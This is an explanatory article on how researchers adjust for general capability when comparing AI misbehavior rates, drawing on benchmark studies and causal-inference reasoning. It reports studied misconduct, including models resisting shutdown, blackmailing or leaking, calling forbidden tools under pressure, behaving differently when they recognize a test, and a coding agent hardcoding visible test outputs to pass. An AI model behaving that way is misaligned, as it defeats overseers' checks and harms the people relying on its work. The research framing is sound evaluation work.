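# Adjusting for general capability when comparing misbehavior across AI models

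## Why capability complicates comparisons of misbehavior

Adjusting for general capability means comparing how often AI models misbehave while accounting for how capable they are overall. Researchers now measure how often language models, and agents built on them that act through software tools, deceive users, cheat on tasks, comply with harmful requests or sabotage work. These models also differ greatly in how well they do almost everything else, and this difference in skill affects their measured rates of misbehavior.

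Suppose testers put two models through 100 runs each of simulated office work that offers some chance to cheat. Model A misbehaves in 12 percent of its runs, and model B, which is much less capable, misbehaves in 4 percent. The gap has several possible explanations. A may only be better at carrying out the misbehavior, while B tries and fails. A may have understood the scenario, while B never noticed that there was anything to exploit. The two developers may have given their models different safety training, the stage at which a developer uses examples and feedback to teach a model to refuse harmful requests and respect its instructions. Or A may be more inclined to misbehave.

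### Rates, dispositions and capability

The 12 percent is a misbehavior rate, the share of test runs in which a model does the unwanted thing that the testers are counting. A disposition, which many papers call a "propensity", is a model's tendency to behave in a certain way when it is able to. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally describes capabilities as what a system can do and propensities as what it tends to do. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, draws much the same line between misalignment, which concerns whether a model will behave as intended, and dangerous capabilities, which concern what it can do.

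General capability is the common ability that makes a model do well or badly on most benchmarks (fixed sets of test items with scoring rules) at once. Its existence is an empirical finding. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared chat models on twelve benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning and found an average correlation of 67.5 percent between pairs of benchmarks. A capability score estimates general capability from benchmark results, in the simplest case by averaging them.

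Testers have to infer a model's disposition from how often it misbehaves, and that inference is easy to get wrong. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) objects that the usual method, which reports one overall percentage across many prompts, mixes propensity with capability whenever the test situations vary in difficulty. Even when capability plays no role, different dispositions can produce the same rate. A model that seldom interferes with its own shutdown may care little about self-preservation, or it may be generally reluctant to meddle with processes that humans set up. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) uses this example and points out that the two explanations predict different behavior when the threat to the model looks nothing like a shutdown.

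### Four sources of one gap

The closest real example of models A and B comes from smartphone agents. For *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 700 moments from real phone sessions at which the next tap could, say, approve a payment or give away private data. They classed each model's next action as safe, unsafe or not useful. AutoGLM 9B, a small and weak agent, took the unsafe action in 9.5 percent of cases, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 10.4 percent. But AutoGLM's action was not useful in 71.5 percent of cases, against 27.6 percent for Gemini. Among the remaining actions, a third of AutoGLM's were unsafe, compared with about a seventh of Gemini's. Tang and colleagues treat "not useful" as a description of what happened on the screen rather than proof of inability, though the category grew when they took the screenshots away.

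The same ambiguity sits inside AgentHarm, a widely used benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks. Its score records how much of the harmful task a model completes, so a failed attempt counts as safe, as Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, note. Among the 18 models in their main comparison, the best AgentHarm score went to Llama-3.1-8B, which had the second-lowest result on GPQA, an exam of graduate-level science questions. Its score alone does not settle whether it refused or fumbled. (The model with the lowest GPQA result did badly on AgentHarm, so weakness is no guarantee of a good score.)

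Lower capability can also raise the measured rate of misbehavior. Some misbehavior consists of missing a right answer, such as stating a falsehood or giving in to a user who is mistaken. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a study of models that misbehave after further training on narrow data, points out that such training may leave a model less able to recall the fact or resist the user. The measured rate then rises even though the model's disposition hasn't changed. The study therefore flags any model whose capability score drops more than five percentage points below that of the model it came from.

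A model's understanding of a scenario is separate from its skill in acting on it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, wrote 35 workplace scenarios that each contain a threat to the model, such as a planned shutdown, and an opportunity to respond improperly. The model has to infer both from emails and tools. The team then checked the model's written reasoning for signs that it had noticed the threat, the opportunity and the impropriety. They argue that misconduct with full understanding points to a failure of values, while misconduct with partial understanding may point to a gap in capability. Models that understood more did not necessarily misbehave more. Gemini 3 Flash misbehaved in 54.6 percent of runs and showed full understanding in only 30 percent of its responses, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 misbehaved in 0.2 percent and showed full understanding in 99.8 percent.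 Written reasoning is imperfect evidence of understanding, since a model may act on considerations that it never writes down. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, make the same distinction for harmful requests, because a model that misses the harm needs different safeguards from one that sees it and goes ahead. A capable model may also recognize that the scenario is a test and behave differently as a result.

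Safety training helps shape a model's disposition, so it is not an alternative to the explanation that A is more inclined to misbehave. It matters here because it need not follow capability at all. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how often models decline to continue misconduct that is already under way. Claude 4.5 Haiku declined in about 92 percent of cases, and the larger but older Claude 4.5 Sonnet in about 76 percent. A model's release date predicted its conduct better than its size did, and the paper tentatively attributes Haiku's lead to more recent safety training.

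All four sources usually operate together. Järviniemi and colleagues, of the UK AI Security Institute, collected more than 600,000 samples from 23 models, but they do not treat their findings about differences between models as conclusive, because the models differ so much in capability, training methods and awareness of their situation.

### Five invented models

The statistical tools researchers use for this problem are simple enough to show on a tiny dataset. The made-up figures below are for a panel (the set of models in a comparison) that contains A, B and three other models.

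| Model | Capability score | Misbehavior rate | Rate on the fitted line | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 30 | 4% | 2.8% | +1.2 |
| C | 40 | 3% | 4.8% | −1.8 |
| D | 50 | 8% | 6.8% | +1.2 |
| E | 60 | 7% | 8.8% | −1.8 |
| A | 70 | 12% | 10.8% | +1.2 |

A rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. The usual formula, Spearman's, starts with the difference between each model's capability rank and its misbehavior rank. Here four of the five models differ by one place and A by none, so the squared differences add up to 4. The formula multiplies that sum by 6, divides by n(n² − 1), where n is the number of models, and subtracts the result from 1, which gives 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. A value of +1 means identical rankings, −1 means reversed ones, and 0 means no relation. Researchers often flip the misbehavior scale so that higher means safer, which would turn this 0.8 into −0.8. Wang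 and colleagues do this, and across their 21 models capability has a rank correlation of −0.44 with safe conduct in scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail or leak, so more capable models tended to behave worse. Capability's correlation with success at ordinary customer-service tasks was +0.60.

A regression line is the straight line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points. For these five models, the line is rate = 0.2 × capability score − 3.2. A model's residual is its actual rate minus the rate the line predicts. A and B both have a residual of +1.2. The eight-point gap between their rates is exactly what the line predicts for a forty-point difference in capability, so they tie in an adjusted comparison, and C and E come out best.

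The line could slope upward because more capable models succeed at misconduct more often, or because the more capable models in this panel happen to come from developers who did less safety training. The fitted line would be the same in either case. A straight line is also a crude fit for percentages, and this one predicts a negative misbehavior rate for any model that scores below 16.

Chance also complicates the comparison. A confidence interval is a range of plausible values given the data; a 95 percent interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95 percent of repetitions. With 100 runs each, A's interval runs from about 7 to 20 percent and B's from about 2 to 10, and the true gap between them could be anywhere from under one to about sixteen percentage points. Lynch and colleagues collected 20 runs per model, which they judged enough to show that a behavior recurs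 in a model but too few to rank models by rate.

Both the number of models and the number of runs limit the evidence. With five models, 8 of the 120 possible orderings give a rank correlation of 0.8 or more by chance. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks across seven models, but the correlation across 18 models was +0.02.

A confounder is a common cause of two things, which makes them move together without either causing the other. Release date is a likely confounder because newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more recent safety training, so capability and good conduct can rise together even if neither causes the other. Capability is itself the confounder when two safety tests both reward general skill. The tests will then rank models similarly, but the similarity will reveal little about safety. To check for this, Wang and colleagues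 ranked the models on each test, removed from each set of ranks whatever the capability ranking could account for, and correlated the residuals. AgentHarm and a separate test of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training) still had a correlation of +0.72. The interval around that figure, which allows for models from one developer resembling each other, runs from +0.17 to +0.97, so the correlation is probably real but its size is very uncertain.

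### What adjustment is supposed to answer

Researchers adjust for capability to answer three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether a safety benchmark measures anything besides capability. Ren and colleagues use the word "safetywashing" for passing off gains in capability as gains in safety, and they use the 67.5 percent average correlation among capability benchmarks as a reference point. A safety benchmark that correlates with capability about that strongly measures little else. They count anything under 40 percent as low, and add that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good.

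Another question, which A and B raise, is whether one developer's model behaves worse than another's at equal capability. The answer is often yes. In the smartphone study, MobileAgent 3.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 did almost equally well on ordinary phone tasks (52.8 and 53.0 percent), yet MobileAgent took the unsafe action in 34.8 percent of risky moments and Claude in 7.9 percent. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) found that fourteen models could all do a shopping task nearly equally well but differed almost threefold in how well they worked out which task the user wanted. Working that out is arguably a skill too, so the result is weaker evidence about disposition than it first appears. On a wider panel of 41 models, Wang and colleagues found that models with similar exam scores differed in safety from one developer to the next, but they draw no causal conclusion, partly because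 exams may miss the abilities that agents use.

The remaining question is whether misbehavior rises as models improve. Here capability is the cause under study, rather than something to adjust for as in the other two questions. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* separates several ways capability might increase risk. More capable models may be more likely to become seriously misaligned without their developers noticing. People will also use them more and give them more access, and the models will be better at causing harm if they try to. A test that puts every model in the same scenario with the same tools holds access fixed, so it cannot measure the risk that comes from greater access.

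The evidence on the trend is mixed so far. On AM-Bench, the smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 misbehaved more (18.5 percent for the smallest, 12.5 percent for the largest). In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), where twelve models ran simulated vending businesses, the rank correlation between a model's profit when working alone and its rate of misconduct was close to zero (−0.07). Wang and colleagues' correlation of −0.44 shrank to −0.16 when they expanded their sample from 21 models to 40.

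Subtracting capability is a strange way to look for a trend in misbehavior, whatever the true trend is. Suppose that the line through the five invented models slopes upward because more capable models notice more chances to cheat. Then the extra 0.2 points of misbehavior for each point of capability are the trend the researcher is looking for, and a researcher who subtracts them and reports that A and B tie has removed it from the results.

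## Correlation studies: how closely safety measures track general capability

To check whether a safety benchmark measures anything besides capability, researchers can start by scoring a set of models on it, estimating the same models' general capability, and calculating how closely the two rankings agree. Ren and colleagues named the result the benchmark's "capabilities correlation" in 2024. Later studies used newer models and different tests, and their results vary a good deal.

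### Building the capability score

Ren and colleagues start with a table in which each row is a model and each column is a capability benchmark, such as MMLU (exam questions from many academic subjects), GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) or HellaSwag (everyday common sense). They rescale each column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so each cell shows how many standard deviations a model is above or below the models' average on that benchmark.

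Next they compute the Spearman rank correlation between every pair of columns and arrange the results in a square matrix. They chose rank correlation because the more common Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves, so a few outlying models can distort it.

The capability score is a weighted sum of a model's rescaled benchmark results. The weights are the first principal component of the benchmarks' correlation matrix C, which is the unit eigenvector v with the largest eigenvalue λ, so Cv = λv. A benchmark gets a larger weight the more strongly it correlates with the others. Dividing λ by the number of benchmarks gives the share of the variance in the models' ranks that this component explains.

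In an invented example, an exam correlates 0.8 with both a mathematics test and a reading test, and those two tests correlate 0.5 with each other. The largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix is about 2.41, so the first principal component explains 2.41/3, or 80 percent, of the variance. Its weights are 0.63 for the exam and 0.55 for each of the other tests. A model that scores one standard deviation above average on the exam, 0.5 above on mathematics and 0.2 below on reading gets a capability score of about 0.8.

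Ren and colleagues did this separately for 24 base models, trained only to predict text, and 22 chat models, trained further to follow instructions. The first component explained 72 percent of the variance among base models and 71 percent among chat models. These figures follow largely from the average correlation of 67.5 percent between capability benchmarks. The share that the first component explains can't be lower than the average of all the entries in the correlation matrix, including the 1s on the diagonal, and for a dozen benchmarks that average would be about 70 percent. The score also had a correlation of 0.96 with the logarithm of the computation used in training, so within this panel it is close to a measure of how much computation the developer used.

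The last step is to correlate the capability score with each safety benchmark, again by rank. The result depends on which models are tested, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. They used 22 chat models from seven developers, all open-weight (anyone can download them). Seven were from Alibaba's Qwen1.5 family. The 22 models ranged in size from 1.8 billion to 110 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Such a wide range tends to strengthen any correlation with capability, because the differences in capability are large compared with other variation. A group of similar frontier models would probably show weaker correlations on the same tests.

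### Results for chat models in 2024

Ren and colleagues flip scores where necessary, so that a positive correlation means more capable models are safer.

| Safety benchmark | What it scores | Capabilities correlation, chat models |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (MC1) | Picking the true answer over common falsehoods | +0.83 |
| ETHICS | Judging everyday moral scenarios | +0.80 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Power-seeking and ethical violations in text-based games | +0.46 to +0.55 |
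| HarmBench (direct requests) | Declining harmful requests | −0.37 to +0.24 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's views | −0.73 |
| WMDP | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.86 to −0.87 |

TruthfulQA's correlation is well above the 67.5 percent reference point, and Ren and colleagues conclude that the benchmark measures nothing meaningfully different from general capability. They suggest that larger models may be better at telling facts from popular errors, or may have seen the questions in training. The ETHICS average combines differing results, with a correlation of 0.77 for questions about virtue and only 0.41 for those about duties.

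The correlations in the middle of the table are harder to interpret. With 22 independent models, a correlation of 0.46 would have a 95 percent interval from about 0 to 0.75. Several of these models share a developer and a training recipe, so they are not independent and the real uncertainty is larger.

WMDP's strongly negative result follows almost entirely from how the test works. Its 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity stand in for knowledge useful in building weapons or attacking computers. Researchers use it to check whether they have removed such knowledge from a model, so a low score is good. Models that do well on other exams also do well on this one. Their accuracy has a correlation of about +0.87 with the capability score, which becomes −0.87 when the sign is flipped so that higher means safer. When Ren and colleagues built a capability score from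 knowledge benchmarks alone, the correlations for WMDP's three subjects were between −0.93 and −0.96, while a score built from mathematics tests gave −0.65 to −0.69. The result indicates that hazardous knowledge grows along with general knowledge, but it is not evidence about whether a model would misuse that knowledge or help someone else to.

Refusals can make even this interpretation less clear. When a later team gave WMDP to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2026, the model refused 666 of 1,000 questions, and the team scored each refusal as a wrong answer. This scoring makes a model that knows the answers but won't give them look like one that doesn't know them, so WMDP's correlation with capability would shrink in a panel with many such models.

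### Do benchmarks measure what their labels promise?

That later team's much larger study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of which were meant to measure some aspect of safety. The team dropped four benchmarks on which the best model barely beat the typical one, and four on which the answer format had scrambled the rankings. They grouped the remaining 48 by the concept each is meant to measure, such as reasoning, bias or refusal, and then checked whether benchmarks in the same group rank models alike and benchmarks in different groups rank them differently.

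Safety benchmarks often failed this check. Bias and refusal benchmarks frequently had near-zero or negative correlations with others in their own group. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another. The correlation with capability was strongly negative for privacy and unsafe behavior, which is consistent with the 2024 result for WMDP, one of the three benchmarks in the unsafe-behavior group.

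The clearest single case is BBQ, a test of social bias. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't provide enough information. A biased model may answer "John", but so may an unbiased model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues took BBQ's average correlation with reasoning benchmarks, ignoring signs, and subtracted its average correlation with the other bias benchmarks. The difference was 0.15, with a 95 percent interval from 0.07 to 0.23, so BBQ accuracy is more closely correlated with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Ren and colleagues had found a similar pattern on the BBQ questions whose passage contains the answer. Base models' accuracy on those questions had a correlation of 0.9 with capability, compared with only 0.25 on the ambiguous questions. BBQ accuracy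 is often the only measure of bias in developers' recent model announcements, and an improvement there may just mean that the new model is better at reading comprehension.

Desai and colleagues also found that how a benchmark is scored can matter more than the concept it measures. Benchmarks on which another language model grades free-form answers tended to rank models similarly, whatever they were supposed to measure. In a regression predicting how strongly two benchmarks correlate, sharing a score format had about twice the effect of sharing a concept (0.275 against 0.138). Two safety tests can therefore rank models similarly to each other, and differently from exam-style capability tests, because of how they are graded.

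### One alignment factor

A benchmark designed around behavior gives a different result. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models from nine developers on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviors, including strategic deception, sycophancy and long-horizon sabotage. Many of the scenarios are conversations in which a simulated user pushes for something improper. Claude Opus 4.5 graded each response from 1 to 5, and its grades had a correlation of 0.84 with those of human raters on a sample of 50 scenarios.

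Petrova and Burden then analyzed the 37 behaviors with the technique that produced the capability score. Models that did well on one behavior usually did well on the rest, and 95 percent of correlations between pairs of behaviors were positive. The first component explained 60.2 percent of the variance and the second only 7.8 percent. They call the first component a general alignment factor, by analogy with the general factor in human intelligence research.

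The one exception was self-preservation, which had a slightly negative weight (−0.113). Petrova and Burden take this to mean that well-aligned models show less self-preserving behavior. But their rubric gives high marks for good conduct, so a negative weight would mean that models with high marks elsewhere did slightly worse on self-preservation. The weight is too close to zero to give either reading much support.

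For the 19 models that also had a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of benchmark performance from the research group Epoch AI, the Pearson correlation between the index and the alignment factor was 0.72. Differences in capability therefore account statistically for about half of the variance in the factor (0.72² ≈ 0.52). With 19 models, the 95 percent interval for the correlation runs from about 0.40 to 0.89, so the shared variance could be anywhere from about a sixth to nearly four-fifths.

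A common cause may explain some of the overlap. The closed models, available only through their developers, averaged 4.05 and the open-weight models 3.41, a gap that Petrova and Burden attribute partly to heavier investment in alignment training at the major laboratories. Those laboratories also tend to build the most capable models. Among the three Mistral models, the largest had the lowest score (2.92, against 3.05 for the smallest), so size alone did not ensure better behavior. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that the single factor could be a by-product of developers applying similar training to many behaviors at once. They also note that 24 models are few for a factor analysis of 37 behaviors.

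### Agents that need no skill to misbehave

Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025), in *PropensityBench*, tried to keep capability from affecting the results. Each of their 5,874 tasks gives an agent two tools that would finish the same job. One is safe, and the instructions forbid the other and describe the harm it would cause. Every call to the safe tool returns an error, with a message making clear that the agent is not at fault. The agent also receives up to twelve increasingly urgent messages about deadlines, costs or its own replacement. A run counts as misbehavior if the agent ever calls the forbidden tool. That tool takes no inputs, so even a weak model can use it.

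Across twelve models, the misbehavior rate ranged from 10.5 percent for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its Pearson correlation with ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer, was about 0.10. Sehwag and colleagues conclude that general capability is largely decoupled from the propensity to misbehave. They describe the 0.10 as a link between capability and misbehavior in one place and between capability and safety in another, which are opposite claims. The inconsistency matters little because, with only twelve models, the 95 percent interval around 0.10 runs from about −0.50 to +0.64, so the data are compatible with a substantial trend in either direction.

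The study does show that differences between models can be due in large part to factors other than capability. Qwen 3 8B, a small open-weight model, misbehaved in 75.2 percent of runs, almost as often as the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rankings also changed with the test conditions. Gemini 2.0 Flash had one of the lowest misbehavior rates in the panel without pressure, at 3.7 percent, and one of the highest with pressure, at 77.8 percent. When the researchers gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name but left the warnings in place, the rate for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8 to 59.3 percent. The 0.10 correlation was measured under one of these conditions, with pressure and an alarming tool name, and could have been different under the others.

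When asked directly, the models said in more than 99 percent of cases that they were not allowed to use the forbidden tool, so their misbehavior did not come from ignorance of the rules. This is a reason for caution about benchmarks like ETHICS, which score models on recognizing what is wrong.

### Coding agents that pass only the visible tests

Stronger models look better on *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure of success without doing the intended work. Its 30 programming tasks range from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. A coding agent gets a written specification and visible tests that check each feature separately. Hidden tests check the same features in combination. For example, a database program might join tables and group rows correctly in separate queries but fail when one query does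 both. The reward-hacking gap is the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones.

The gap between pass rates on visible and hidden tests was smaller for models with higher MMLU scores, though it never reached zero. But nearly every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, so the gap was roughly the share of hidden tests the agent failed, and a smaller gap more or less meant that the agent wrote better software.

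The failures that Zhao and colleagues inspected by hand support this reading. The agents often built each feature separately and never connected them, and weaker models did this more. Deliberate cheating was much rarer. In one case, OpenAI's Codex was asked to build a C compiler and stored the expected outputs of the visible tests in a 2,900-line lookup table. It passed 97 percent of those tests and failed every hidden one. Zhao and colleagues say that the typical database failure is not deliberate reward hacking. They also tried adding combined-feature tests to the visible set. The gap fell from 35 to 9 points on the database task, grew by 25 points on the compiler task and hardly moved on several others, which suggests that the agents found the combinations hard to build even when the tests rewarded them.

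Capability largely determines a model's score on both SpecBench and WMDP. That capability counts as good behavior on SpecBench and as a hazard on WMDP, so the two scores correlate with capability in opposite directions. The sign of either correlation is therefore weak evidence about a model's disposition.

### Correlation and slope

A reader of the 2024 paper raised a further question, about the difference between correlation and slope. Correlation measures how consistently a safety measure changes with capability. The slope of the regression line measures how much it changes. For Pearson correlation r the two are linked by

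slope = r × (standard deviation of the safety measure ÷ standard deviation of the capability score).

A test on which all models score almost the same can have a high correlation and a negligible slope. The five invented models from the previous section illustrate this. In the table below, the second panel shows the original misbehavior rates divided by ten, and the third shows new rates that are higher and more scattered.

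| Model | Capability score | Original rates | One-tenth of the rates | Scattered rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 30 | 4% | 0.4% | 10% |
| C | 40 | 3% | 0.3% | 40% |
| D | 50 | 8% | 0.8% | 5% |
| E | 60 | 7% | 0.7% | 45% |
| A | 70 | 12% | 1.2% | 30% |
| Spearman correlation | | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Pearson correlation | | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| Slope (percentage points per point of capability) | | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.45 |

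Dividing all the rates by ten doesn't change either correlation, but it reduces the expected difference between the weakest and strongest models from 8 points to 0.8. The scattered panel has less than half the original correlation but more than twice the slope. That panel would matter more to someone choosing between models, even though capability predicts a given model's rate less reliably there.

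The reader argued that safetywashing depends on slope. It works only if the safety score rises noticeably with capability, since developers wouldn't advertise a half-point improvement. The reader proposed reporting either the correlation together with how much the benchmark's scores vary across models, or the slope alone. But slopes depend on the test's units, so unlike correlations, they can't be compared directly between a test scored on a five-point scale and one scored as a percentage.

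SpecBench shows that a steep slope can have a loose fit, although its horizontal axis is task length instead of capability. The gap in the worst tenth of runs grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, but program size explained only 21 percent of the variance, a correlation of about 0.46.

### Why the sign depends on the behavior and the test

More capable models will look safer on tests where the safe response takes skill, such as TruthfulQA or SpecBench, and more dangerous on tests where the unsafe response takes skill. HarmBench shows the second effect among base models, which have no safety training. Its correlations with capability in that group were between −0.41 and −0.54, presumably because the stronger models wrote more usable answers to harmful requests. Among chat models, which have learned to refuse, the correlations were scattered around zero.

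Chat training shifted the correlation with general capability in different directions on different tests. On the part of the benchmark CyberSecEval 2 that checks whether a model refuses to help with cyberattacks, the correlation went from −0.25 among base models to +0.55 among chat models. On another part, which checks for security flaws in code that a model is told to write, it went from −0.43 to −0.90. Chat training evidently taught larger models to refuse to help with attacks but did not stop them from writing insecure code.

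Two sycophancy tests may correlate with capability in opposite directions. The questions that Ren and colleagues used briefly describe a user and then ask for an opinion, and the score counts how often the model's answer matches what that user would think. Matching the user's views takes some skill at inferring them, which may be why larger models did it more. In a typical sycophancy scenario from Petrova and Burden, a user with startup experience presses the model to withdraw a sound criticism of a business plan. Skill helps the model resist, because it needs to know that its criticism is sound. Their sycophancy measure has a positive weight in their alignment factor, which rises with capability. Newer models probably don't fully explain the difference, because Desai and colleagues put the older questions in the unsafe-behavior group, which still had a strong negative correlation with capability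 in 2026. The comparison is indirect because neither 2026 study reports sycophancy's own correlation with capability.

Researchers also confuse the sign of these correlations. Petrova and Burden write that MACHIAVELLI scores correlate negatively with capability in the 2024 study, and take this as a hint that the benchmark measures something other than capability. Under Ren and colleagues' convention, the correlations are positive because the more capable models did less harm. Raw counts of harm would give a negative sign, but a negative correlation shows as close a link to capability as a positive one of the same size. Desai and colleagues therefore ignored signs when they checked what BBQ measures.

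### Is a high correlation a defect?

Ren and colleagues advise researchers to spend more of their time on benchmarks whose scores have a low correlation with general capability. They argue that computing power keeps getting cheaper and models keep improving, so problems that go away with scale will be solved anyway, and scarce safety research should go to the other problems. They also ask the makers of new safety tests to report this correlation.

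Yet they want new training methods to raise the correlation. It is good if a safety property improves whenever a model gets more capable, even though safety researchers can't then take credit for the improvement. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It made larger models less toxic, which was hard to achieve by training on text alone. A high correlation is therefore a reason to work on something else, but it doesn't make the benchmark a bad one. Ren and colleagues similarly say that a test of dangerous capabilities that closely tracks general capability, as WMDP does, is useful for monitoring a growing danger.

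The advice is weakest where it moves from a correlation across today's models to a forecast about future ones. The correlation depends on how the models rank, not on how safely they behave. Five models that behave safely in 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent of runs could have a perfect correlation with capability while the best of them still fails half the time. Ren and colleagues concede that some properties with high correlations will improve without being solved. The forecast also assumes that whatever produced the correlation will continue. If the strongest models behave well because their developers spend the most on alignment training, as the gap between closed and open-weight models suggests, then a developer that scales up without that spending shouldn't expect the same result.

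A low correlation with capability can mean that a test measures a disposition that doesn't vary with capability. It can also occur because the test has too few questions to tell models apart, as Ren and colleagues point out, or because its scoring format differs from that of capability benchmarks. Scores that were pure noise would have a capabilities correlation of zero. So a new safety test needs evidence that it agrees with other tests of the same disposition and that it measures something other than capability.

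Tests of over-refusal, which measure how often a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, come closer to meeting both conditions than most. One of them, OR-Bench, ranks models much as other over-refusal tests do and quite unlike tests of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension. On the statistic that linked BBQ to reasoning, it scored 0.52 to 0.62 higher for its own label than for those three. Models that refuse more harmless requests usually refuse more harmful ones too, so better scores on over-refusal tend to come with worse scores on refusing harmful requests. These are still raw correlations, because Desai and colleagues did not remove general ability from their comparisons. They suggest that future studies subtract the first principal component before comparing benchmarks.

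## When adjusting for capability removes the effect being studied

Subtracting general capability before comparing safety tests, as Desai and colleagues suggest, works when capability is a nuisance that moves several scores at once. It gives a wrong answer when capability is part of the effect under study or a by-product of something else that matters. Researchers can't tell from a regression which case applies, because the same numbers fit all of them, so they have to make assumptions about what causes what.

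### Three places for capability in a causal diagram

Epidemiologists draw such assumptions as diagrams with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Leaving out an arrow is also a strong assumption, because it means that one thing has no direct effect on the other. In the diagrams below, a "recipe" is a training method that a developer may or may not use.

| Role of capability | Diagram | Result of holding capability fixed |
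|---|---|---|
| Confounder | score on test 1 ← capability → score on test 2 | Removes agreement that comes only from skill |
| Mediator | recipe → capability → misbehavior | Blocks part of the recipe's effect |
| Collider | recipe → capability ← other factor → misbehavior | Creates a false link between the recipe and the other factor |

Holding capability fixed means comparing equally capable models, either by selecting such models or by adjusting for capability in a regression. Researchers want this comparison when capability is a confounder, as it is for two safety tests that both reward skill.

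A mediator is a step through which a cause produces its effect. If a training recipe makes models more capable, and capability makes them misbehave more, then capability is a mediator, and comparing only equally capable models leaves out that part of the recipe's effect.

A collider is a common effect of two causes. When capability is the collider, its causes may be related among models of equal capability even if they are unrelated among models in general. A model that reached a given capability without the recipe probably had more of the other factor.

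*A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019) shows exceptions to the common rule of controlling for everything settled before the treatment and nothing that came after it. A variable that precedes the treatment can be a collider between two unmeasured causes, in which case controlling for it can bias the estimate, and some variables that follow the treatment are harmless to control for. Capability follows training and plausibly affects conduct, so controlling for it is seldom harmless when the question is what training does.

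### The mediator case

The total effect of a recipe on misbehavior is the change that adopting it causes, whether directly or through its effect on other things, such as capability. The direct effect is the change that would remain if capability stayed the same.

Suppose that a new recipe raises capability by 1 unit and that each unit of capability adds 5 percentage points to the misbehavior rate. The recipe also adds 2 points by some other route, perhaps because it rewards models for pleasing a flawed grader. The total effect is 1 × 5 + 2 = 7 points, and the direct effect is 2. Four invented models follow these rules exactly:

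| Model | Recipe | Capability | Misbehavior rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Old | 0 | 10% |
| Q | Old | 1 | 15% |
| R | New | 1 | 17% |
| S | New | 2 | 22% |

The models with the new recipe average 19.5 percent and those with the old one average 12.5 percent, a gap of 7 points. Q and R, which are equally capable, differ by 2 points. A regression on both recipe and capability also gives 2 points for the recipe. Both numbers are correct, but a developer deciding whether to adopt the recipe needs the 7-point figure, because the models it releases will also have the extra capability.

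Reporting the 2 as the recipe's whole effect is over-adjustment. *Overadjustment Bias and Unnecessary Adjustment in Epidemiologic Studies* (Schisterman, Cole and Platt, 2009) defines this as controlling for an intermediate step between cause and outcome, or for a measurable consequence of that step. Capability scores are the second kind of variable because they are consequences of capability. They are also noisy, so adjusting for them only partly blocks the path through capability.

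Their example uses records of about ten million births in the United States. Babies whose mothers smoked were 2.49 times as likely as others to die within 28 days. Adjusting for birth weight reduced the ratio to 2.03. But smoking probably slows growth in the womb, and poor growth lowers both birth weight and the chance of survival, so the adjustment probably removed some of the harm of smoking from the estimate.

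Over-adjustment can make an effect look larger as well as smaller. Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026), in *Not always towards the null*, simulated a study of education and breast cancer in which education lowers risk by reducing smoking and raises it by other routes. In total, education raised risk by 2 percentage points, but adjusting for smoking made the increase appear to be 13 points. Adjusting for a variable on one causal path shrinks the estimate toward zero if the remaining paths affect the outcome in the same direction, but makes it grow or change sign if they work in the opposite direction.

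The change of sign could easily happen with AI models. If the invented recipe included better safety training and directly lowered misbehavior by 2 points, while the added capability still raised it by 5, the total effect would be +3 and the adjusted effect −2. The developer could truthfully announce that its new model is safer than others of equal capability, even though it misbehaves more often than the old one.

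Sometimes the direct effect is the right target. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* tested whether training on narrow data changes a model's disposition, and damage to the model's abilities was an unwanted side effect. Across its models, changes in capability correlated weakly and negatively (−0.04 to −0.27) with changes in four kinds of misbehavior, so larger losses of ability went with slightly more misbehavior. The study compared each model with a partner trained comparably on different text, which should have lost a similar amount of ability, instead of subtracting capability. The models trained on the harmful text still shifted more.

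### The collider case

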